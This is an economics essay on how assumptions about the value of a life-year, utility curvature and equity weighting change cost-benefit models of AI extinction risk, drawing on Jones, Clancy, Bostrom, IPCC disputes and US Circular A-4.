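If a one-year delay for safety research cut the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points, it would be worthwhile in both columns with γ of 2 or 3. With log utility, it would be worthwhile only in the second column, so the mismatch would reverse the decision. The numbers are rough because the first term counts only people alive today, while Jones's model also includes later generations.

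Houlden models a six-month pause differently and finds that low curvature can favour waiting. In his model, AI brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly extinction risk, which the pause lowers to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. The largest gain is 3.27 per cent, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 per cent.

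The two results differ because Houlden's planner also chooses how long to run the AI. With low curvature, the planner runs it for decades, so a small cut in the yearly risk greatly reduces the total risk. With high curvature, the planner soon switches it off, so a pause can remove little risk. In the table above, the reduction in risk is the same whatever the curvature, so low curvature only increases the loss from waiting. Whether counting consumption gains supports a delay therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes once, when AI arrives, or continues for as long as people use it.

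## Can a utility function fitted to Americans describe the whole world?

When the previous section applied Jones's model to the world, it assumed that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption everywhere. Jones fitted that ratio to Americans, and his own formula gives a lower one for anyone who consumes less. With γ = 2, the formula is

v = 7c − 1,

where c is consumption relative to the US average. With log utility it is v = 6 + ln c. The table applies both to poorer people, with US consumption at $40,000 a year (own calculations).

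| Consumption per year | Share of US average | Ratio, log utility | Value of a life-year, log utility | Ratio, γ = 2 | Value of a life-year, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 1 | 6.0 | $240,000 | 6.0 | $240,000 |
| $20,000 | 1/2 | 5.3 | $106,000 | 2.5 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | 1/4 | 4.6 | $46,000 | 0.75 | $7,500 |
| $5,700 | 1/7 | 4.1 | $23,000 | 0 | $0 |
| $800 | 1/50 | 2.1 | $1,700 | −0.9 | −$700 |

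The row for a quarter roughly describes the average person in the world. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) puts 2019 output per person at about $16,600 for the world and $63,400 for the US, adjusted for price differences. Without that adjustment, the world average is closer to a sixth of the US level. At a sixth, the ratio for γ = 2 is only 0.17 (own calculation). The bottom row is close to living standards in the least developed countries, which Jones puts at about a fiftieth of those in the US.

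### Why a negative value is a fault of the formula

A ratio of zero means a person doesn't care whether they live another year or die. Someone with a negative ratio would pay to increase their own risk of death. With γ = 2, the ratio would be negative for everyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. It would also be negative for the average American of 1870, at about −0.6 if consumption has grown as much as output since then (own calculation).

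Poor people do not behave this way. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, cite a study of what families in rural Kenya would give up for clean water. It implies a value of $769 to $3,006 for preventing a child's death, which is very low by US standards but still positive. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, a study of economic growth that Jones co-wrote, find that γ = 2 would make the value of life negative in 84 of 101 countries in 1960. They consider this hard to reconcile with the values measured in poorer countries.

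The fault comes from fitting the curve at a single point. With γ = 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the US level, and Jones chose the 7 to fit Americans. The amount subtracted is 1 for an American, 4 at a quarter of US consumption and 50 at a fiftieth, so utility is negative below one seventh of US consumption. If Jones had instead assumed that people at a quarter of US consumption value a year of life at 6 times their annual consumption, the constant would be 28 and the multiple for Americans would be 27 (own calculation). Neither version is based on evidence about people whose consumption is far from the fitted point.

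Jones mentions a stricter test from the economist Sherwin Rosen, that the ratio should not fall below one. People would presumably give up their consumption to stay alive, since they lose it anyway if they die. This is the yearly version of the floor that Hammitt and Robinson proposed for poor countries. With γ = 2, the ratio falls below one when consumption is less than about $11,400 a year, which is above the world average. With log utility, it falls below one only when consumption is less than about $270 a year (own calculations).

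Log utility still lowers the ratio a lot in the poorest countries. Jones and Klenow used log utility to value the life of a 40-year-old in 13 countries, starting from about $6 million in the US.

| Country | Value of life at age 40 | In years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| US | $5.9 million | 170 |
| Mexico | $1.2 million | 118 |
| China | $200,000 | 73 |
| India | $110,000 | 53 |
| Malawi | $10,000 | 13 |

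If the value of life in India were the same multiple of consumption as in the US, it would be about $350,000 (own calculation). Jones and Klenow report that their parameters gave a negative value to some years of life for some people in the poorest countries, and they accept that this may understate welfare there.

### The elasticity that the function implies

These low values follow from the income elasticity of Jones's function. The value of a life-year in dollars is u(c) / u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the numerator rises by 1/v per cent and the denominator falls by γ per cent. The elasticity is therefore

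ε = γ + 1/v.

For an American, the elasticity of the value of life with respect to consumption is about 1.2 with log utility and 2.2 with γ = 2. At a quarter of US consumption, it is still 1.2 with log utility but 3.3 with γ = 2, because v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, has fallen to 0.75 (own calculations).

Most measured elasticities are far lower, at 0.5 to 0.7 within the US and about 1 between countries. Log utility is at the upper end of the range consistent with the international evidence, and γ = 2 is well outside it. A modeller can't use γ = 2, apply one utility function to everyone and also match an elasticity near 1.

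Suppose the modeller gives up γ = 2. Adhami and colleagues show that the ratio is the same at every level of consumption if γ equals 1 minus 1 divided by the ratio. With a ratio of 6, γ is 0.83 and utility is 6 × c^(1/6), which is unbounded. In Jones's simple model, a planner with this function who faces growth of 10 per cent and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year would never stop the AI, because the planner stops only when the ratio reaches 10 and it would stay at 6 however rich people became. Extinction would therefore become certain in the long run (own calculation). So a function that fits the measured elasticity gives a worse answer about AI than log utility does.

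Adhami and colleagues also try a curvature that rises with consumption. It equals 2 for Americans in 2006 and falls at lower consumption just fast enough to keep the value of life from going negative in any country they study. With their US ratio of 4.9, a person at a quarter of US consumption has a ratio of about 1.7, compared with 0.5 if curvature were 2 at every level of consumption (own calculations). At ten times US consumption, curvature would be about 8, so rich people would gain even less from AI than in Jones's model. However, Adhami and colleagues chose the curve to avoid negative values, so the lack of negative values is not evidence that the curve is right. The elasticity for Americans also remains about 2.2.

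The other option is to give each country its own function, with c measured against that country's consumption today. The ratio is then 6 everywhere, as the previous section assumed for its world average. This would make sense if people judged their lives by the standard of living they were used to. Jones and Klenow say such habits, or a wish to keep up with the neighbours, could shrink the gap in utility between rich and poor countries. But they would also shrink the benefits of AI, because people would get used to the new consumption too.

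A single fixed utility function may not even describe Americans over time. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use growth in the US value of a statistical life to estimate how much better off people have become. They find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a standard fixed function implies that it only about doubled. But their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate, and a rate four percentage points higher would turn the gain into a fall of more than half.

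The assumption that γ = 2 at incomes below the US level seems the most reasonable one to drop. Jones prefers a γ above 1 because a γ of 1 or less would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. That argument concerns the curve above today's US consumption, whereas the measured elasticities mostly describe people at or below that level. The two parts of the curve need not have the same curvature, and of the simple functions, log utility fits the lower part best.

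### Would poorer people accept a larger gamble?

Jones remarks that people in the poorest countries and Americans on low incomes "would be more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to become much richer. This is because extra consumption is worth more to them relative to a year of life.

In Jones's simple model, an AI that brings 10 per cent annual growth and a 2 per cent annual risk of extinction is worth running only while the life-value ratio is below 5. The average American has a ratio of 6 and would therefore refuse to run it. With log utility, a person at a quarter of US consumption has a ratio of 4.6 and would run it for about four years, until their consumption reached 37 per cent of today's US average. The table shows the total risk of extinction that people at different consumption levels would accept (own calculations).

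| Consumption, as a share of US average | Log utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 10% |
| 1/4 | 7% | 22% |
| 1/10 | 23% | 35% |

Higher curvature makes rich people more cautious about AI, but here it makes poor people bolder. Much of that boldness comes from the fault described above, that γ = 2 gives their lives so little value. Jones's remark holds only if the elasticity is above 1. At 1, everyone has a ratio of 6 and refuses. At 0.85, a person at a quarter of US consumption has a ratio of 7.4 (own calculation) and is more cautious than an American. The measured elasticities are so close to 1 that the direction of the effect is uncertain.

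If poor people accept the gamble only because they are poor, their willingness is also a weak moral reason to expose them to it, especially when there are safer ways to make them richer. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would raise the person at a quarter of US consumption to the same 37 per cent in 19 years, with no risk from AI (own calculation).

One can reply that poverty is what makes the gain valuable. Ignoring poor people's willingness to take risks would impose rich people's caution on them, and a 19-year wait is long for someone with 30 years left to live. I find this convincing as long as poor people would receive the gain.

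People outside the US may see less growth than Americans, and the person in the example would refuse the risk if their growth were slightly lower. With a ratio of 4.6 and a risk of 2 per cent, the person accepts only if their own consumption grows by more than 9.2 per cent a year (own calculation). If the US economy grew by 10 per cent and theirs by 8, they should refuse.

Clancy estimates that new technology has taken about 54 years to spread from the countries that develop it to the average person in the world, whereas an engineered pandemic could spread everywhere in weeks or months. Someone with 40 years left to live would gain nothing from income that arrived 54 years later. AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, but the danger would probably still arrive before the income.

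Health has a better record. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, valued longer lives across countries with a single utility function. For each country they imagined a person who receives its average income every year and faces its death rates at every age. They then worked out how much extra yearly income, w, would have been as good for that person as the fall in mortality:

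u(y + w) × A(old death rates) = u(y) × A(new death rates),

where y is income at the end of the period and A is the number of years a person can expect to live, with later years discounted. Adding w to y gives what they call full income. The table shows their results for 1960 to 2000, which Elías, in *La Salud como Capital Humano Parte 2*, reproduces in a set of lecture slides. The growth rates of income alone and the percentages in the third column are own calculations.

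| Countries | Life expectancy | Yearly value of the gain | Yearly growth, income alone | Yearly growth, full income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest half in 1960 | 41 to 64 | $1,456 (47% of income) | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Richest half in 1960 | 65 to 74 | $2,076 (11% of income) | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 41 to 46 | $72 (5% of income) | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The gain from longer lives in the poorer half of countries was worth less in dollars than in the richer half, but much more as a share of income. Becker and colleagues conclude that inequality between countries fell after the Second World War once longer lives are counted, although inequality in income alone did not fall before the 1990s. Medical progress therefore reached most poor countries, often faster than income growth did. Sub-Saharan Africa is a large exception, and its people would have the most to gain from AI-driven medicine.

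### A model fitted to the average person in the world

A modeller can avoid extrapolating from Americans by fitting the function to the world average. Clancy does this in a study of whether a charity should try to speed up science, given that new biology might let small groups engineer deadly viruses. The study concerns biotechnology and not AI, but it weighs the same three things as Jones's models. Its utility function is

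u = 2 + ln(y / y₀),

where y is a person's income and y₀ is today's world average. Being dead has a utility of zero.

The 2 comes from the moral assumptions of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Clancy worked, not from a VSL. The 2 means a year of life at average income is worth about two years' income. Saving one year of life is as good as raising the incomes of 200 people by 1 per cent for a year.

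Jones's log function gives the same average person a ratio of 4.7. Clancy's function gives an American, whose income is 3.8 times the world average, a ratio of 3.3 instead of 6 (own calculations). Evidence on what poor people would pay is thin, so it is hard to say whether Clancy's ratio of 2 is too low. According to Adhami and colleagues, World Health Organization thresholds for cost-effective health spending imply a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 4.5. That range includes Clancy's 2 and Jones's log result for many poor countries, but the thresholds are rules for health budgets and don't directly measure what people would pay.

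The lower ratio greatly increases the risk a planner would accept from AI. If AI brought 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent risk of extinction each year, a planner with Clancy's function would run it for 30 years and accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction over that time (own calculation), whereas a planner with Jones's function and US consumption would never start it.

Although Clancy's function is fitted to the average, it still gives negative utility to people with less than 14 per cent of average income, or about $2,200 a year (own calculations). It also assigns more value to saving a richer person's life, which Clancy calls undesirable. Neither problem affects the results, because everyone alive at a given time has the same income in the model. But the function would need changing before anyone used it to compare countries.

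### Health gains and catastrophe in one function

Clancy adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year. A year of life that medicine saves adds u to the total, and a year that an engineered pandemic destroys subtracts the same u. The total counts income gains through y.

A simplified version shows how this works. A parent can slow science by one year, which would delay by a year the time when such pandemics become possible. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of that dangerous period, and U the utility of a whole life. Letting science continue costs the child and the grandchild d × U each. It benefits only the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to have an effect. If science raises the grandchild's lifetime utility by a proportion x through income and h through health, the break-even risk is

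d* = (x + h) / 2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 per cent. Dividing this by the 2 in the utility function gives x = 0.125 per cent. Life expectancy rises by about a third of a year each year, and Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, so h is 0.26 per cent. The break-even risk is then about 0.2 per cent a year.

Only x depends on the value of life. With Jones's ratio of 6, x would fall to 0.04 per cent and the break-even risk to 0.15 per cent (own calculations). Tripling the value of a life-year lowers the break-even risk by only about a fifth, because most of the benefit of science in this model comes from longer life.

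The full model adds population growth, a 74-year lag between research and its effect on the average person, and a 2 per cent yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. Its break-even risk is about 0.15 per cent a year, and Clancy's preferred version, which treats health more realistically, gives 0.12 per cent. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021.

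Clancy compares these break-even thresholds with forecasts from a tournament in which experts on biological risks debated with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The experts' forecasts imply an extra risk of about 0.04 per cent a year, compared with about 0.002 per cent for the superforecasters. Both are well below the thresholds, so speeding up science looks worthwhile as long as the worst outcome is no worse than a very deadly pandemic. In Clancy's preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

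The conclusion is much less secure if a pandemic could end civilisation. The experts put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than the superforecasters do. If the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare, one version of the model implies that science should not go faster. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth far more than that to change the answer. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who disagrees could reach the opposite conclusion using the same value of a life-year.

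## What does equity weighting change?

An equity weight corrects income-scaled values for the fact that each dollar matters more to a poorer person. It multiplies each person's gains and losses by

weight = (reference consumption / own consumption)^η.

The reference is the consumption level at which a dollar counts as one dollar. If the reference is $40,000 and η is 1, a dollar gained or lost by someone who consumes $4,000 counts as $10. If η is 2, it counts as $100, and if η is 0, all dollars count the same.

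*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) derives the weight from diminishing marginal utility. In the standard utility function, one more dollar adds c^(−η) units of utility for a person who consumes c. The weight is this marginal utility divided by the reference person's. A weighted sum therefore measures the change in total wellbeing, expressed in the reference person's dollars. The parameter η is the same as the curvature γ in Jones's models.

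Multiplying an income-scaled value by the weight gives

weighted value of a life = value at the reference × (own consumption / reference consumption)^(ε − η).

The table applies this to the person who consumes $4,000, using a value of $6 million for a life at the reference consumption of $40,000 (own calculations).

| Income elasticity (ε) | No weight (η = 0) | η = 1 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
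| 0.5 | $1.9 million | $19 million | $48 million | $190 million |
| 1 | $0.6 million | $6 million | $15 million | $60 million |
| 1.5 | $0.2 million | $1.9 million | $4.8 million | $19 million |

With equity weighting, all lives have the same value when ε equals η. A poorer person's life has a higher value than a richer person's if η is larger than ε, and a lower value if η is smaller.

If a single utility function of Jones's kind sets both the value of a life-year and the equity weight, a poor person's year can't be worth more than a rich person's. In such a function, the income elasticity of the value of a life-year is γ + 1/v, which is above γ as long as that value is positive. Setting η equal to γ makes the weighted value of a life-year simply its utility, converted into the reference person's dollars. With log utility, a year for someone at a tenth of US consumption is then worth 62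 per cent of an American's year. With γ = 2, the function wrongly gives that person's year a negative value, −$1,200, and the equity weight multiplies this by 100 (own calculations). The very high values in the table arise only when ε and η come from separate evidence that no single function of this kind can fit.

### The choice of reference

Suppose rich people pay $2 million for a safety measure that saves one poor person, and ε and η are both 1. If the rich person's consumption is the reference, the life is worth $6 million and the cost is $2 million. If the poor person's is, the life is worth $600,000 and the cost counts as $200,000. The benefit is three times the cost either way (own calculations). Bressler compares the choice of reference to measuring a journey in miles or kilometres.

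The choice does matter when someone quotes a weighted figure alone or compares it with an unweighted cost. In the example, someone who compared the $600,000 with the full $2 million would wrongly reject the measure. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* reports that weighted estimates of the harm from carbon dioxide differ by a factor of about 100 depending on the reference region.

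### Why weights often cancel

Suppose each person's life is worth k years of their own consumption, and AI gives each of them g years' worth of extra consumption. Person i consumes cᵢ and has weight wᵢ. The weighted gains, as a share of the weighted value of all lives, are

Σ(wᵢ × g × cᵢ) / Σ(wᵢ × k × cᵢ) = g / k.

If life values and consumption gains are both proportional to income, no set of equity weights can change their ratio or the risk cutoff, because both weighted sums contain the same factor, Σ(wᵢ × cᵢ), which cancels. This is true of utilitarian weights, weights that strongly favour the poor, and even weights that favour the rich.

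The table shows the total gain from AI as a share of the value of all lives in the earlier world of 1 billion rich people and 7 billion poor people, with η = 1 (own calculations). A life in either group is worth 150 years of that person's consumption, and AI brings gains worth ten years of consumption.

| Who gains | No weights | Weights on lives and gains | Weights on lives only |
|---|---|---|---|
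| Everyone | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Only the rich | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Only the poor | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

When everyone gains, equity weighting raises the total gain from $680 trillion to $3,200 trillion and the value of all lives from $10,200 trillion to $48,000 trillion, so the gain stays at 6.7 per cent of the value of all lives. Weighting matters a great deal when only one group gains. The poor account for 41 per cent of the unweighted value of lives but 87.5 per cent of the weighted value, so the weighted result depends mostly on what happens to them.

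Weighting lives but not gains produces the 1.4 per cent in the first row. A modeller can do this without noticing, because using the US value for everyone already weights lives. In *When All Lives Matter Equally*, Farrow shows that if people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income, a government that uses one value for everyone implicitly applies an equity weight with η equal to ε. Farrow suggests that analysts could apply the same weight to other benefits and costs. In a model of AI, weighting consumption gains as well would restore the 6.7 per cent.

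Equity weights would not change Jones's published cutoffs, because everyone alive at a given time has the same consumption in his models. Weights affect the results only if a model separates rich and poor people and gives them different proportional gains or different life-value ratios.

The rich and poor groups' ratios differ if ε is not 1. When ε is 0.5, a poor person's life is worth 474 years of their consumption, compared with 150 for a rich person. The gain to everyone is then 3.5 per cent of total life value without weights and 2.3 per cent with them. When ε is 1.5, the gain is 9.3 per cent without weights and 16.6 per cent with them (own calculations). Weighting moves the result towards the poor group's own ratio, which is 2.1 per cent when ε is 0.5 and 21 per cent when it is 1.5.

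The same rule applies to medical benefits. In the earlier example, medicine added 10 per cent to the value of rich people's lives and 2 per cent to the value of poor people's, and income-scaled values gave a cutoff of 6.3 per cent. Weights with η = 1 lower the cutoff to 2.9 per cent, the same as when one value is used for everyone.

Equity weights are also less accurate for large gains, because they measure the value of one more dollar. With log utility, they value a doubling of consumption for a year at a full year's consumption, but the rise in utility is worth only 0.69 of that (own calculation). For gains as large as those in Jones's growth scenarios, adding up utilities directly is safer.

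### The precedent in climate economics

Governments have already argued over a report that valued lives unequally. The report was by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its chapter on the social costs of warming, by the economist David Pearce and his colleagues, valued lives at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. *Global row over value of human life*, by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), describes how delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the chapter at a meeting in Geneva. India's environment minister had earlier called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory".

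The critics thought the life values could determine whether the world acted on climate change. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, said the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2 per cent. The Independent reported that other calculations, which valued all lives equally and added omitted kinds of damage, put the loss at up to a quarter of the world's wealth each year. Those calculations changed both the life values and the kinds of damage counted, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the life values.

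In its submission, GCI rejected values proportional to income, partly on the grounds that developing countries had not caused the problem. Meyer also pointed out that the chapter valued lives in poor countries as if those countries would stay poor, even though other IPCC work projected their emissions on the assumption that they would grow richer.

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He also said that using the average value for everyone would hardly change the conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for using the rich countries' value.

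The IPCC's final *Summary for Policymakers* reported that economists had no consensus on how to value statistical lives across countries. Using the world average for everyone could leave total damage unchanged but raise poor countries' share of it, while using the rich countries' value would increase the total severalfold.

Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce later answered their critics in more detail in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (1998). They found that estimates of climate damage are quite sensitive to equity weighting and to the values placed on each kind of loss. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, part of its next assessment, credits them and others with showing that a single average value implies income weights with an exponent of one. It presents the average value as a way to treat lives equally while staying close to the unweighted approach. The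 IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says that the panel had recommended uniform average values for this reason.

Using the average value for every life leaves the total loss from extinction unchanged, but it raises the estimated loss from a danger that kills mostly poor people. In the two-group world, average consumption is $8,500, which gives an average life value of $1.275 million. Multiplying this by 8 billion people gives $10,200 trillion, the same as the unweighted total (own calculation).

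Bressler estimates that 83 per cent of the climate change deaths caused by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide occur in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The EPA scaled life values by income in its 2023 estimate of the harm from emissions, so a death in Europe counted, on average, as much as 29 deaths in Niger. The table gives Bressler's estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne emitted, here in 2025.

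| Valuation | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Income-scaled lives, as in EPA's method | $237 |
| World average value for every life | $380 |
| Equity weights, US average income as reference | $3,567 |
| Extra priority to the worse off, same reference | $11,839 |

Every row has the same number of deaths, one per 7,309 tonnes. The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest, whereas switching between two well-known approaches to discounting changes the cost only fourfold. The cost in the second row is 60 per cent higher (own calculation) rather than several times higher, which gives some support to Pearce's claim about averages.

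Much of the jump to $3,567 comes from using US income as the reference. World average income is about a quarter of US income, so using it instead would reduce the figure to about $930 or less with any exponent of 1 or more. That is at most four times EPA's figure, instead of 15 times (own calculations). The higher figure is correct for an American who wants to know how large a personal loss would do as much harm as a tonne of carbon dioxide. It should not be used in a sum that counts other people's costs in unweighted dollars.

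If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the deaths would not be concentrated among the poor in this way. Equity weights would matter less because of who died than because of who would have shared the benefits if AI had succeeded.

### Income weights in US guidance

The US government briefly allowed equity weights in its analyses. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, to let agencies weight benefits and costs by income for the first time. The revision set η at 1.4 and used the US median income as the reference. If the median is $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.66 for a household on $25,000 and as about 10 cents for one on $400,000 (own calculations).

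Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank, supported the weights because a dollar is worth more to someone with less money. It gave the example of a proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government. In an unweighted sum, the recipients' loss and the government's gain cancel out, however much the recipients need the food.

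In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi called the weights the most problematic part of the new circular because they would turn benefit-cost analysis away from testing efficiency. Kenkel, another economist who commented on the draft, also objected that it departed from standard practice. A related argument is that taxes and benefits can redistribute income at lower cost than regulations can. If the government spends $100,000 to protect a poor family's $25,000 house, the family would probably prefer $50,000 in cash. This argument is weaker for the world as a whole, which has no common tax system.

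The circular told agencies not to weight lives when they used one value for everyone, because that value already contained a weight. This is right in principle, but the implicit weight equals the circular's own weight only if ε is also 1.4. With US estimates of ε, which are 0.5 to 0.7, using one value for everyone gives the lives of people with a third of the median income an implicit weight of only 1.7 to 2.2, while the circular weighted their dollars by about 4.7 (own calculations).

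Copying this rule into a model of AI could cause a large error. In the two-group world, suppose a modeller values every life at the average of $1.275 million but weights consumption gains with η = 1.4. If everyone gains ten years' consumption, the gain is 2.9 per cent of the total value of life with a poor person's consumption as the reference, 8.3 per cent with the average and 73 per cent with a rich person's (own calculations). These percentages differ because the choice of reference changes the value of the gains but not the value of the lives. If the modeller applies the same weights to both, the reference cancels out and the gain is always 6.7 per cent.

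The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so its weights were in force for less than a year before OMB revoked it. Circular A-94, the companion guidance on federal programmes, contained the same weights until OMB's director revoked it in April 2025 and restored the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Some economists still favour an update to Circular A-4, including Cordes (2026), who supports one with caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

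### Which weights should a planner use?

The main positions disagree most when some people gain and others lose. Suppose AI carries a 3 per cent risk of extinction and would bring ten years' worth of extra consumption to the rich alone. If the value of life is scaled to income, each rich person has an expected gain of $208,000 and each poor person an expected loss of $18,000. The rich could offset each poor person's loss by promising them $20,000 if everyone survives. The table gives the total under each position, with the rich person's consumption as the reference (own calculations).

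| Position | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted willingness to pay | +$82 trillion | +$82 trillion |
| Utilitarian weights (η = 1) | −$1,050 trillion | +$170 trillion |
| One value for every life, consumption unweighted | −$1,050 trillion | −$1,050 trillion |
| Extra priority to the poor (exponent of 2) | −$12,400 trillion | +$1,050 trillion |

Supporters of unweighted willingness to pay respect the trade-offs people make with their own money and leave redistribution to politics. They would approve the AI because the rich gain enough to compensate the poor, even if the payment never happens.

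Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, consider this rationale weaker for global problems than for domestic ones, because compensation across borders is less likely. Without compensation, an unweighted sum of dollars is equivalent to a sum of wellbeing that favours the rich just enough to cancel the extra wellbeing a poor person gets from each dollar. They also note that economists usually adjust foreign incomes for local prices. A policy can show a net gain in these adjusted dollars even though the winners could not compensate the losers with actual money.

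Utilitarian weights count everyone's wellbeing equally, so the AI is rejected without the payment and approved with it. Their weakness is that someone has to choose η. At an elasticity of 1, the circular's η of 1.4 would make saving one poor person worth as much as saving 2.5 rich people, which few supporters of equal concern intend. Viscusi and others also doubt that one utility function can describe everyone.

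Using the same value for every life has the clearest moral appeal, and US agencies already do this domestically. But it still means rejecting the AI in the last column, even though both groups expect to gain by their own valuations. It values the risk to a poor person as a rich person would, but counts the $20,000 at face value, although that is five years' consumption for the poor person.

Utilitarian weights reflect that a dollar does more for a poor person's wellbeing. Weights that give priority to the worse off also give that wellbeing extra importance. Bressler knows of no government that uses these priority weights in benefit-cost analysis. In the table, they lead to the same decisions as utilitarian weights, but with larger totals. Like utilitarian weights, they would cancel out if everyone's gains and life values were proportional to income.

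### Does priority to the worse off favour earlier AI?

Bostrom argues that equity weighting changes the conclusions, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and more to gain. He adds that people who are old or sick may die before the odds improve.

In one example, half the population is sick and has 10 years left to live, the other half is healthy and has 40, and a successful AI would give everyone 60. The sick would accept a risk of up to 83 per cent and the healthy up to 33 per cent. The highest acceptable risk for the whole population is 58 per cent if all years count equally, and 67 per cent if sick people's years count double (own calculations).

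Giving priority to the worse off favours speed only if they share fully in the benefits. If the treatment reached only the healthy, giving double weight to the sick would lower the cutoff from 29 to 25 per cent (own calculations). Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside his paper.

It is also hard to decide who is worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority, which favours an earlier launch, while if it is people who have lived the fewest years, the young get priority, which favours a later one. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less.

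Bostrom prefers to count total lifespan. He suggests that in rich countries, people of around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already outlived most others. This again favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the effect unclear.

All these versions give priority according to how people would fare without AI. A planner could instead give priority to whoever ends up worst off, including a child killed in an AI catastrophe. This favours caution, especially on behalf of the young. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, and the planner values total lifespan by its logarithm, so that extra years matter most in short lives. The cutoff for a 10-year-old with 60 years left falls from 25 to 11 per cent, while the cutoff for a 70-year-old with 10 years left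 falls only from 67 to 63 per cent (own calculations).

Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But if old people get priority, their concern for the young also gets extra weight, which he thinks would slightly favour waiting.

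## How does the choice change how much to spend on reducing the risk?

The models so far are about whether or when to adopt AI. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much the US should spend to make a catastrophe less likely. He weighs this spending against the deaths a catastrophe would cause. The calculation includes no averted deaths to offset those deaths, so the value of life does not cancel out.

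Jones starts with COVID-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of Americans. They responded by cutting back their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's output. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could make sense. But there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount, so Jones builds a model instead of relying on this comparison.

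### The spending rule

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety is at its best level when the last dollar spent on it adds as much to expected welfare as the last dollar consumed. Rearranging that condition gives

s / (1 − s) = e × δ × R.

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and R is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, e, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.

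For an average American, R is about 180. Jones multiplies this by a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers a cautious guess, to get spending of 1.8 per cent of GDP. The result is proportional to R, so an R of 100 would give about 1 per cent, and the HHS value of $14.1 million would give 2.5 per cent (own calculations).

The full version of the model replaces the guess about effectiveness with more detailed assumptions. The chance of extinction in ten years' time is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which Jones's slides show as a cut from 1 to 0.75 per cent. With curvature of 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. The table gives some of Jones's variations.

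| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

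More effective spending can lower the best amount, because a smaller sum then does most of the work.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the effectiveness of spending over wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

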